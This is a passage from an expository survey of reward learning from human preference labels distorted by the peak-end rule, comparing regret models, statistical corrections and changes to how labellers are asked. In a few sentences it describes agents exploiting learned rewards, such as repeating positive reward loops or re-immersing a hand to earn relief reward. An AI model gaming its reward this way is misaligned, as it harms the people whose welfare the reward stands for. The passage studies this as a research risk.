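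Biased behaviour can also be more informative than rational behaviour if the learner models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave drivers one of four reward settings with different rewards for speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four settings, so the learner could infer almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough, so the learner could infer much more from their behaviour.

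One of the simulated biases, Extremal, resembles the peak half of the peak-end rule. Simulated people with this bias aim for the best single moment and neglect duration. In small random environments, a learner with a correct model of the bias inferred rewards better from these people than from fully rational ones, at least when the bias had the right strength. But the simulated people were planning actions rather than judging past experiences, and they gave endings no special weight. The result suggests that peak-end labels could be informative, but it does not show how informative they are.

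Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one using the standard model. Similarly, Horter and colleagues reported more recently that their method, which gives less weight to suspect labels, improves the learned reward even when it detects biases imperfectly.

Theorists have also extended the analysis from actions to comparisons. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers learners that cannot fully observe the situation and may have mistaken beliefs about it. Its bound on the error in the estimated reward has one term for the finite number of labels and another for the mistaken beliefs. But the paper keeps the standard formula for how people choose, so it does not cover labellers who judge by peak and end. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*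 (2026) drops the assumption that people's behaviour stays the same over time and infers rewards from people who are still learning.

### Regret as a rival explanation

All of this assumes that labellers give extra weight to endings because of how they remember or summarise what they saw. They might instead be thinking about what happens next, as in the regret model of Knox and colleagues. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

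V(start) − [R(clip) + V(end)]

where R is the partial return and V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given situation. A clip that leaves the agent in a good position has lower regret, so people who judge by regret will care how clips end even if their memories are perfect.

Knox and colleagues tested the model on 1,812 choices from 50 people recruited online. They learned a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and pays a dollar or two for most moves. They then compared short clips of the van moving. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

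The regret model predicted individual choices modestly better than the partial-return model. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Learners that assumed regret also needed fewer labels to produce near-optimal driving. With enough labels, learners using either model succeeded, although Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return learner.

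The participants knew the van's goal and the price of every move, which probably encouraged them to think ahead. The study is good evidence that people consider the future when they judge progress towards a goal, but weaker evidence of how they judge pain or pleasure.

The regret model cannot explain the cold-water choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that regret and partial return make identical predictions when two clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The two trials begin and end with the student's hand out of the water, so both models predict that people will choose the shorter one.

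A standard learner also works much better with regret labels than with peak-end labels. Knox and colleagues (2024) show that, from regret labels, it learns how far each action falls short of the best available one. It wrongly treats these shortfalls as rewards, but an agent that minimises them still behaves optimally. This works because a clip's regret is the sum of its steps' shortfalls. A peak-end score is not such a sum, because a step's contribution depends on whether it comes last and whether another step is worse.

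Estimation errors can still keep an agent from finishing its task. If a sequence of actions returns the agent to where it started and has a positive total reward, the agent can repeat it forever. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues found that whether such loops existed was a good predictor of whether treating the shortfalls as rewards would help or hurt. Staying in cool water at +2 per step is one such loop. An agent's failure to stop therefore doesn't prove that its labellers followed the peak-end rule.

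If labellers judge by regret, correcting for the peak-end rule would remove real information. Knox and colleagues describe two clips from a task with a reward of −1 per step. Each clip lasts two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. The clip that moves towards the goal has a regret of 0 and the one that moves away has a regret of 4, so people who judge by regret would choose the first about 98% of the time. A learner that assumes the peak-end rule has no term for getting closer to the goal. It would attribute the preference to the rewards of the worst and last steps, and the agent might learn to value those steps instead of reaching the goal.

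### A test to separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with two comparisons. One is between complete episodes that both begin and end with a dry hand and contain the same cold and cool steps in opposite orders. The other is between the two clips just described, which come from the middle of a task. The table gives the predicted chance that people choose the first option in each pair.

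| Comparison | Partial return | Regret | Peak-end rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cold, cool" or "cool, cold" | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Towards the goal or away from it | 50% | 98% | 50% |

The first comparison would also show whether endings get special weight. The two orders have the same average, so someone who judges by the average would have no preference. Labellers would need to know the episode is over, or they might prefer the milder ending because they expect the improvement to continue.

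Another approach is to show people the same clips but change what they expect to happen next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) illustrate why expectations matter with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car will drive well enough to stay on it. In the paper's experiment, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. If people had judged only the peak and end of what they saw, their preferences would have stayed the same. Expectations about the future therefore affect some labels, though memory may affect them too.

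Varying the delay before people answer would help show the role of memory. Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, ran nine studies with 569 participants and found that preferences depended on when rewards occurred and when people evaluated them. If the weight on endings changes with delay while the clip and its likely continuation stay the same, expectations about the future probably don't fully explain that weight.

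Until someone runs such tests on reward-learning labels, the type of clip is the best guide to whether to correct for the peak-end rule. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of full trajectories, partly because regret and partial return then agree if the trajectories start and end in the same state and the environment is deterministic. But full trajectories also have real endings and can differ in length, and peak-end judgments distort the inferred reward most under those conditions. With short clips cut from the middle of a task, a preference for good endings is more likely to reflect what the labeller expects next, so correcting for the peak-end rule is more likely to do harm.

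## Correcting the labels by modelling how people judge

A reward learner that models people as judging an episode by its peak and end can infer from their labels how much worse cold water is than cool water, but not whether cool water is unpleasant at all. Unless someone supplies that fact separately, the learner can't determine whether the agent should cut the episode short.

### Working backwards from the score

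The correction calculates a peak-end score for each episode, S = w × peak + (1 − w) × end, and puts the difference between two episodes' scores into the logistic formula. The learner searches for the step rewards and the weight w that make the observed labels most probable. It then discards w, and the agent trains to maximise the plain sum of the step rewards.

In the running example, every step of Short is cold, so its score is the value of one cold step. Long has a cold step as its worst and a cool step as its last. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

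S(Long) − S(Short) = (1 − w) × (cool − cold)

Labellers choose Long 88% of the time, which requires a difference of 2. If w is ½, then cool − cold = 4, which is right.

These labels don't determine w, since a gap of 8 with w = ¾ would fit them equally well. Comparing a single cold step with a single cool one isolates the gap, because the peak and the end of each clip are then the same step and w drops out. People choose the cool step 98% of the time, which implies a gap of 4, and the first comparison then gives w = ½. This estimate is sensitive to the exact percentage, because small changes near 100% imply large changes in the gap. If labellers chose the cool step 97% of the time, w would be about 0.42, and at 99% about 0.56.

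Most steps in a clip are neither the worst nor the last, so the labels carry little information about them. When labellers are evenly split between "cold, cool, dry" and "cold, dry, dry", the corrected learner can infer only that cool water is no worse than cold water. To learn more, it needs clips in which the cool step is the worst or the last. Cutting clips at random points provides some.

The learner also has to infer which step is the peak, because that depends on the rewards it is estimating. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* handles a similar problem by alternating between estimating where the peak lies and updating the values. The method used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it moved objects. The version with a hidden peak predicted when people would intervene with an average error of 1.11 seconds, compared with 0.94 for a simpler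 version in which value falls steadily until the person steps in. This shows that a model borrowed from psychology can be less accurate than a simpler one, but it is weak evidence about peak-end labels because interrupting a robot is a different act from scoring an episode.

### When people judge in some other way

The evidence for the exact peak-end formula is mixed, so the learner may assume the wrong rule. Suppose it is given the true value of a cold step, −8, and assumes the peak-end rule with w = ½. The table shows the value it would infer for a cool step, whose true value is −4, from comparisons of Short and Long.

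| How labellers judge | Chance of choosing Long | Standard learner's value for cool | Corrected learner's value for cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-end, w = ½ | 88% | +2 | −4 |
| Peak-end, w = ¾ | 73% | +1 | −6 |
| Plain average | 79% | +1.3 | −5.3 |
| Ending alone | 98% | +4 | 0 |
| Sum | 2% | −4 | −12 |

In the first four rows, labellers show some form of duration neglect. In all four, the standard learner rates cool water as pleasant and the corrected learner does not. Getting the exact rule right seems to matter less than allowing for duration neglect at all. This fits the simulations by Chan and colleagues, in which learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often beat the standard model.

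If labellers add up the moments, as in the last row, the correction makes the learner value cool water below cold water, and the agent will choose a cold step over a cool one. At −12, the cool step is both the worst and the last step of Long, so Long scores −12, which is 4 below Short and matches the 2%. About a third of the cold-water participants chose the shorter trial, so a single formula could be wrong for many of them. Overstating the weight on the peak is also risky. With w = 0.9, the learner would attribute ordinary peak-end labels to a gap of 20 and value cool water at +12, which is worse than making no correction.

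### The missing zero point

The table assumed that the value of cold water was known, but it can't be inferred from peak-end labels. Adding a constant to the value of every step doesn't change any predicted choice, but it raises the total value of longer episodes more than that of shorter ones.

| Cold, cool | Score of Short | Score of Long | Chance of choosing Long | Sum of Short | Sum of Long |
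|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8, −4 | −8 | −6 | 88% | −16 | −20 |
| −2, +2 | −2 | 0 | 88% | −4 | −2 |

Both rows fit the labels perfectly. An agent that maximises the sum will pick Short with the values in the first row and Long with those in the second.

The standard learner infers the zero point of its reward function from labels on episodes of different lengths, and it gets this wrong when labellers follow the peak-end rule. The corrected learner avoids that error but has no other way to find the zero point, because judgements that neglect duration give no evidence about how much duration should count.

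Armstrong and Mindermann say an unknown constant in the reward is not a problem because it doesn't change the order of preferences. That is true only if all the options last equally long. Knox and colleagues proved that when the options differ in length, even partial-return labels on clips of equal length may fail to identify the right behaviour.

The labels might help narrow down the values if the peak is the moment farthest from neutral, whether good or bad. Adding more than 6 to both values would put the cool step farther from zero than the cold one, making the cool step the peak of Long. People would then choose Long 98% of the time instead of the actual 88%, so the learner could rule those values out. But adding any amount between 4 and 6 would still fit the labels and make Long better in total. This approach also depends on how people score episodes that mix good and bad moments, where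 the evidence for the peak-end rule is especially thin.

A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing equal stretches of time. If the bather is dry once Short is over, then Short plus one dry step lasts as long as Long. Single-step comparisons would show that a dry step is 4 better than a cool one. Short plus a dry step therefore beats Long by 4 wherever zero is set, because moving zero changes both totals by the same amount.

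With this approach, the designer needs to know what the person would otherwise be doing, rather than whether cool water is bad. This is easy to know for a hand in a bucket but much harder for a conversation with a chatbot, because the designer rarely knows what the user will do afterwards. Without that knowledge, the designer has to set a neutral point, perhaps using ratings on a scale with a marked midpoint. Adding up such ratings also assumes that numbers on a pain scale can be meaningfully added, which is disputable.

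### What an ordinary sum can imitate

The standard learner, which adds up rewards, can reproduce some peak-end judgments without any term for the peak. Suppose that clips have three steps and that discomfort comes in three grades, worth −1, −4 and −16. One step at −16 lowers the sum more than three at −4, and one at −4 lowers it more than three at −1, so the clip with the worse peak always has the lower sum. If people judge clips by their worst moment, the learner can match their rankings by making the reward drop steeply enough as discomfort increases.

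This creates a second ambiguity. The three grades may really feel like −1, −2 and −3, with the labeller overweighting the peak, or the labeller may add up the moments accurately and believe that intense pain is disproportionately bad. On the first reading, one step at the worst grade is better than two at the middle grade (−3 against −4). On the second, it is twice as bad (−16 against −8). If the second reading is right, correcting for the peak would erase something the labeller values.

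Comparing clips that repeat the worst step a different number of times can help separate these readings. "Cold, cold, cool" and "cold, cool, cool" have the same worst step and the same last step, so the peak-end rule predicts that people will choose each equally often. If people instead sum the rewards, and cold is worse than cool, they should prefer the second clip, and steeper rewards should strengthen that preference. This test isn't possible if the worst moment is brief in every clip.

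The extra weight people give to endings is harder to model. If each step's reward depends only on the current state, reordering the steps never changes the sum, so no choice of rewards can reproduce the 88% preference for "cold, cool" over "cool, cold". Christiano and colleagues note that their formula can be read as treating people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and suggest that a learner could also infer how people discount moments by timing. To capture a preference for good endings, the learner would have to give later moments more weight.

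A reward that depends on recent history could also capture this preference. In the Atari experiments, the reward depended on the four preceding observations, so in principle it could be higher when the water changes from cold to cool. But if the reward for relief is larger than the penalty for returning to cold water, an agent could gain by putting the bather's hand back in the cold to produce more relief.

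### Other ways to find values behind biased choices

Researchers have tried similar corrections for other biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who give in to temptation. In the model, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience, so the reward's value rises steeply as it gets close. One simulated character, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in.

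The learner built by Evans and colleagues infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience together. In one test, the data showed someone choosing the doughnut shop on two trips and the café on one. A learner without a model of temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, while the learner of Evans and colleagues put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. It could infer this because its model defines a preference by the values before they are discounted for delay. Correcting peak-end labels involves a similar decision to define the person's preference by the summed value of the moments.

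Evans and colleagues checked their model against the intuitions of people who saw the same behaviour. These people, who had already seen evidence that Alice liked the café, rated temptation as the best explanation of her detour. This kind of check is less useful for peak-end labels, because when Varey and Kahneman showed people another person's discomfort ratings, the observers' judgments also followed the peak and the end.

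Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias from data. They illustrate the risk of assuming the wrong bias with a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. A learner that assumed impatience instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

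Shah and colleagues' method trains a neural network to imitate how a person turns goals into actions, then uses the network to infer the person's goals. It needs either some tasks in which the goals are known or an assumption that the person acts nearly optimally. In tests on simulated people with various biases, learning the bias sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They concluded that learners will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

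For peak-end labels, the tasks with known goals could be episodes that people rated moment by moment. A learner could use these to infer how people combine moments, then apply that rule to episodes without such ratings. This works only if people judge both kinds of episode in the same way, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Assuming near-optimal judgment would be worse, because a learner that models people as adding up moments almost correctly can fit the Short and Long labels perfectly by valuing cool water at +2, and the fit would then give no sign of a bias.

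### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour fits any reward. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the person's actual behaviour is compatible with every possible reward. As a result, whatever the agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

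Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd, such as that they want nothing and act this way regardless, or that every action they take is exactly what they want. A realistic account of human error is more complicated, because it would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

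Simplicity is a poor argument for deferring to peak-end labels. Taking them at face value resembles assuming that people want whatever they choose, which simplicity might slightly favour, but it equally favours assuming that people want nothing. Correcting the labels requires the normative assumption that every moment counts and that equal moments count equally. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. They also warn against relying on people's assessments of their own rationality, which can change with details as trivial as question order.

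Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, reached a similar result for a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of reward. If the user misperceives the rewards at fixed rates, they behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options have different chances of reward. In simulations, statistical classifiers that saw up to 800 choices distinguished the two users correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance.

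An experimenter can reveal some biases by intervening. A user with confirmation bias discounts bad news about an option they already trust. If the experimenter makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user will abandon it, but a biased one will keep choosing it. In the simulations, this distinguished biased from unbiased users within 16 to 27 rounds in most cases. The same intervention can fail if the misperception is fixed regardless of what the user already believes.

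The peak-end formula doesn't depend on the labeller's beliefs either, so repeated failures would probably not expose it. Changing the order of the steps would reveal the extra weight labellers give to endings, but even that would only show how people judge. As Biechy and colleagues say of their own method, identifying a bias does not imply correcting it or improving the user's welfare.

### The weights in Preference Transformer

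Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built a reward learner that gives some moments more weight than others. They cite Kahneman's work as a reason to think that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. Their learner scores a clip as

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

where H is the number of steps, r is a step's reward and w is its weight. The reward can depend on everything that has happened in the clip so far. The weight can also depend on what happens later, so a moment can gain importance because of what follows it.

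In their network, the weights in each clip add up to 1, so the clip's score is a weighted average of its rewards. The peak-end rule is the special case in which the worst and last steps have all the weight. Adding a constant to every reward raises every clip's score by the same amount, so the zero point is missing here too.

In *Preference Transformer*, the agent trains on the rewards without the weights, so it maximises the ordinary sum of the rewards. The method therefore corrects the labels rather than deferring to them, since the weights help to explain the labels but are not part of the agent's goal. Kim and colleagues suggest using the weights in training as one future direction, but their examples are choosing more informative comparisons and making training more stable.

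However, the correction is incomplete because the weights won't necessarily capture a peak-end effect. The network could fit the same labels by assigning steep rewards to extreme moments or by rewarding relief after something unpleasant. Those effects would then remain in the agent's goal.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and labelled the clips themselves. In maze tasks, their agents averaged 49, compared with 20 for agents that used the standard learner and 59 for those that received the true task reward. A learner whose rewards could depend on history but that had no weights scored 24. This suggests that the weights helped, although the two networks also differed in other ways. The advantage over the standard learner was much smaller when robot arms handled objects, at 75 against 73.

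The weights rose sharply at critical events, such as when the robot turned towards its goal or flipped over. A labeller who pays special attention to a flip isn't necessarily making a mistake. The results show that modelling uneven attention can produce better robots, but the tests were not designed to detect a peak-end bias or show that the method removes one.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

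To give suspect labels less weight, Horter and colleagues multiply the difference in reward by a number β, so that a label with a β near 0 has almost no effect. A language model, acting as a judge, estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. The judge assesses the answer that the labeller chose, not only the question, so a sound answer to a tricky question keeps its weight.

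The main experiment used about 30,000 test cases covering 29 biases. Each case had an unbiased answer and an answer typical of the bias. Horter and colleagues simulated the labels, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer, and used them to train a reward model and then a language model. This language model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time. Models trained on the same labels with a fixed or random β were correct only about 1.7% of the time, while the original model, before any training on these labels, was correct 42.4% of the time.

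The arithmetic explains why the other models did so badly. If three of every four labels favour the biased answer, lowering β equally for all of them doesn't change which answer wins. The correct answer wins only if its label has more than three times the β of each of the others. The method's performance therefore fell as the share of biased labels rose, from 82.7% when the two kinds of label were equally common to 53.5% when biased labels outnumbered the others by five to one.

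Success also depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. The method improved results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge using 20 annotated examples of each bias. They found the types on which it was systematically wrong and reversed its verdicts there.

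For Short and Long, this method could give cool water's learned value the right sign but not the right size. Labellers choose Long about seven times as often as Short, so the learner will value cool water below zero only if choices of Short have more than about seven times the β of choices of Long. How far below zero depends on the settings of k and θ, and little on how the water feels. If the judge rejected every choice of Long, only choices of Short would remain, and the learner could keep improving its fit by lowering the value of cool water without limit.

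### What would count as the right answer

The questions in the tests by Horter and colleagues had known correct answers. In one of their examples, people read a description of a woman called Linda and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which is wrong regardless of what people prefer, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller and so, by probability theory, the second can't be more likely.

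There is no independent right answer for how good a remembered episode was. Using the sum of the moments as the right answer would guarantee that correction passes the test, and using the remembered score would guarantee that deference does. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They defend doing so only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Experiments have established that people's judgments follow the peak-end rule, but whether this is irrational is disputed.

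Live ratings could test part of the correction. If the learner infers that cool water is 4 better than cold, ratings made in the water should show a matching gap. Ratings made afterwards are less suitable, because the peak-end effect may distort them too. *PREFAB* (2026), a paper on reducing the work of annotating one's own emotions, cites evidence that the effect strongly influences such ratings. A correction that matches them might only be reproducing the effect it was supposed to remove.

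Another possible test is how well a method predicts behaviour. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses this test because nobody can observe a person's true values directly. It tested whether the learned values could identify a person's goal and predict when that person would step in. These tests are useful for evaluating a judgment model, but correction and deference can share the same judgment model and so make the same predictions.

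There may also be no earlier preference to recover from the label. Dandekar and colleagues mention work by Lichtenstein and Slovic on preferences that people form when asked for them. Someone who had no view about the two cold-water trials before comparing them had no hidden preference for the peak-end rule to distort. That person still felt the cold, so a designer could still choose to minimise total discomfort, but the reason would be that discomfort matters, not that the person secretly preferred Short.

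### A preference for peaks that comes from training

Even with the right rewards, training can produce an agent that overvalues peaks. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a simple environment with two ten-step paths. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The other gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With later rewards discounted by 5% per step, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the other 12.81.

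A small neural network learned to estimate these values from 1,000 episodes. It used an eligibility trace, a common technique that passes some of the credit for a reward back to earlier steps. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far back the credit goes. At settings between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network gave the path with the peak a higher value than the steady one, even though its training used no human labels.

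Veselý and colleagues attribute the error to the size of the adjustments. An unexpected reward of 10 changes the network's weights a lot, and because the network uses the same weights for many situations, its other estimates change too. The error disappeared when they switched to RMSprop, a training method that scales down adjustments when recent ones have been large. They suggest that human peak-end judgments might have a similar origin, but an experiment with one small network is weak evidence for that.

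The result means that an agent may favour peaks even if the correction worked. The designer can check by adding up the learned rewards along each path, applying any discount, and comparing the totals with the agent's own estimates. If the steady path has the higher total but the agent gives the peaked path the higher estimate, the problem is in the agent's training, and changing the judgment model will not fix it.

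## Correcting at the source by changing how people are asked

A designer can try to collect labels with weaker peak-end effects instead of correcting the labels afterwards. The learner then has less to infer, and the standard formula may do well enough. Changing the instructions or the question does change how people judge clips, but most of the evidence that this would weaken peak-end effects in labels is indirect.

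### Clips side by side

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lécué showed people each pair of clips side by side. The clips looped endlessly, and people could take as long as they liked to answer. Playing the clips together should prevent biases from viewing order, and looping lets people review every part of a clip many times. Bewley and Lécué hoped this would partly offset the peak-end effect, but they did not test whether it did.

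Looping a clip probably helps most with the effect of endings, because a clip that restarts at once has no clear last moment. It may do less to correct neglect of length, because people who judged written series of discomfort ratings neglected length even though they had nothing to remember.

If the clips differ in length, looping could make the neglect worse. While Long plays twice, Short plays three times. The viewer sees six cold steps from Short (−48) and four cold steps and two cool ones from Long (−40), so Long looks better even to someone who adds up everything on the screen. Bewley and Lécué avoided this problem because their episodes all had the same length. With unequal clips, a designer could keep showing the dry hand after Short finishes until Long finishes too.

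A graph might work better than a video, since Liersch and McKenzie found that graphs eliminated duration neglect. But a graph of discomfort requires moment-by-moment ratings, and a designer who already has those may not need the comparison. Side-by-side display also works only for onlookers, since someone testing an exoskeleton has to try one setting after the other.

### Separate questions about length and average

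Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin proposed asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how good it was on average, then multiplying the two answers. A reward learner can take the length from the recording instead. This is more reliable than asking, since nearly half of the students in the main cold-water experiment did not realise which trial was longer.

People seem to report something closer to the average anyway, even when asked for a total, as Hsu and colleagues found. Neubauer et al. (2020), in *How was your day?*, found that people's end-of-day ratings of their feelings agreed fairly well with the average of their ratings during the day. For negative feelings, the end-of-day ratings were more intense and leaned slightly towards the peak and the most recent moments.

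In the worst case, people asked for an average would give their peak-end score instead. The table shows what multiplying that score by length would achieve.

| Episode | True sum | Peak-end score | Score × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cold steps (Short) | −16 | −8 | −16 |
| Two cold steps, one cool (Long) | −20 | −6 | −18 |
| Four cold steps | −32 | −8 | −32 |
| Four cold steps, one cool | −36 | −6 | −30 |

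Multiplying correctly ranks Short ahead of Long, although the gap is 2 instead of 4. It fails for the longer pair because the cool ending improves the score that the learner applies to all five steps, and this outweighs the added discomfort of the extra step. A milder final minute after a long colonoscopy could have the same effect. The method therefore protects against neglect of length only if people's averages are reasonably accurate, or if the milder ending makes up a large part of the episode.

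This method also needs ratings instead of choices, and the ratings need a meaningful zero. If the designer puts neutral in the wrong place, multiplying by length will magnify the mistake. Still, separate questions show which part of a judgment is unreliable. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) recommends splitting annotation into separable dimensions more generally.

### The wording of the question

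Changing a question takes less work than changing the display. Scharbert and colleagues asked people how they felt four or five times a day for four weeks, then had them judge their well-being in retrospect. They compared a general statement, "In general, I feel happy", with more specific wordings.

Psychological theory supports two opposite predictions about how specific questions change the peak-end effect. If people rely on peaks and ends as a mental shortcut, a specific question should weaken the effect by making them think harder. But a specific question may also prompt people to recall particular episodes, in which peaks and ends stand out, while a general question draws on their idea of how they usually feel. In that case, the specific question should strengthen the effect.

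Scharbert and colleagues found that the wording mattered, and suggest that researchers could use it to reduce peak and end effects. But a more precise question won't necessarily help, because the second theory predicts the opposite. The safest course is to try several wordings on episodes with live ratings and compare the answers. Wording may also affect judgments about a month of everyday life differently from judgments about a short clip.

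### Asking for reasons

A labeller may choose Long because they value an experience that improves, or because they remember the longer trial as less painful. The choice alone doesn't show which, but asking for a reason with each choice might.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected reasons for 350 comparisons between clips of a simulated off-road robot. Annotators picked the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A neural network then learned to predict both the choice and the reasons from the same internal features, so the reasons could influence the learned reward.

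Nayak and colleagues combined this reward with an ordinary task reward, trained the robot, and asked three annotators to compare its behaviour without knowing which method had produced it. The annotators' approval rose from 33% without reasons to 65% with them when the learned reward had a low weight, and from 23% to 67% when it had a higher weight. But a simple penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards did as well or better without reasons, reaching 68% at the low weight and 82% at the higher one. Using reasons and the penalty together gave no further gain in approval. The experiment therefore shows that reasons can help, but not that they are worth the extra effort.

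None of the reasons concerned endings. For Short and Long, a designer could offer labellers the reasons "it ended better" and "it caused less discomfort overall". The second is a factual claim that can be checked against live ratings. Many of the cold-water students would presumably have ticked it sincerely, though it was false. A learner could then treat their choices as mistaken, or give them less weight. Someone who knows that Long contains more discomfort and still prefers its ending gives better evidence of valuing the ending. The test only works if labellers know why they chose, and some may tick whichever reason sounds sensible.

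### Teaching people a rule

The most direct approach is to tell labellers how to judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's labels fit the learner's model of how people judge, instead of changing the model to fit the labels. They used the delivery-van game described earlier and taught every participant the price of each kind of move, while the learner received only the labels.

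They tested three interventions, each with one version aimed at partial return, one aimed at regret, and a control group:

- **Showing the score.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. Across two rounds of data collection, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept labels from 64 people who saw partial returns, 65 who saw regrets and 50 who saw neither.
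- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate the score, practised on example pairs and received feedback on their answers. The partial-return group also learned what not to do, such as choosing a van because it might score well later.
- **Changing the question.** Nine people per group saw either "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

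A follow-up study trained people in the van game, then had them label clips from a spaceship game with different prices. The table shows how often people chose the clip with the better score, first in the control group and then after the intervention.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
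| Training, new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Every intervention aimed at partial return had a statistically significant effect. Regret was harder to teach, partly because people were already closer to it. Participants who learned about regret and then had to learn a new game also found it harder to concentrate. In another experiment, where chance affected the van's route, changing the question did not significantly move labels towards the intended model.

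Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained learners on the labels and checked how often the resulting agent drove nearly optimally. Showing people partial returns helped, except with the largest sets of labels, where the control labels did equally well. Changing the question to direct people towards partial return also helped, as did training people in one game before collecting their labels in another.

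Training people to use partial return in the same game had the opposite result. The labels fitted the learner's model much better, but the learned reward was worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the choice of clips. Too few pairs compared a van that finished early with one still driving, so the learner could not infer the zero point of the reward. Adding 50 computer-labelled pairs of this kind improved the results for every group. Better labels are therefore not enough if the clips leave out information the learner needs.

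The training groups were small, and the researchers replaced many people who misunderstood the game or were inattentive. They removed 19 of 49 participants from the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, so the results apply to people who understood the task well.

### How much training peak-end labels would need

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test for peak-end effects. Their participants added up the known prices of at most three moves, which is easy. People judging cold water have no known numbers for their discomfort, so they may find the rule harder to follow even if they accept it.

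Training that only partly works could still leave large errors. Suppose some labellers learn to add up the steps, while the rest still judge by peak and end. A standard learner that sees their choices between Short and Long would infer these values for a cool step, whose true value is −4.

| Share who add up | Chance of choosing Long | Inferred value of cool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | +2 |
| Half | 45% | −0.2 |
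| Three quarters | 23% | −1.2 |
| Nine in ten | 10% | −2.2 |
| All | 2% | −4 |

About 44% of the labellers have to change their method before the estimate for cool water has the right sign. After that, the estimate improves slowly, because a few labellers who strongly favour Long can offset many who favour Short.

If the training works, combining it with the statistical correction would be a mistake, because the correction would lead to wrong inferences from the labels of people who add up accurately. The designer needs to check how people judge after the training before choosing a judgment model.

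### The value judgment in the instructions

Training people to count every moment assumes that every moment should count, just as statistical correction does. Putting that assumption in the instructions does not justify it, and the resulting labels are no longer independent evidence that people care about the total across all moments.

One reply is that the labeller can at least see the instruction and refuse to follow it. Someone who thinks a good ending is worth some extra discomfort can say so. With a statistical correction, the learner treats that person's choice of Long as an error, and no one is notified.

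The van experiment gives this reply only limited support. After the same-game training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. Yet the partial-return group's labels matched the rule about three quarters of the time, and the learner received only those labels, with no record of people's doubts. People can evidently apply a rule they doubt, particularly when someone is paying them and has marked their practice answers as right or wrong.

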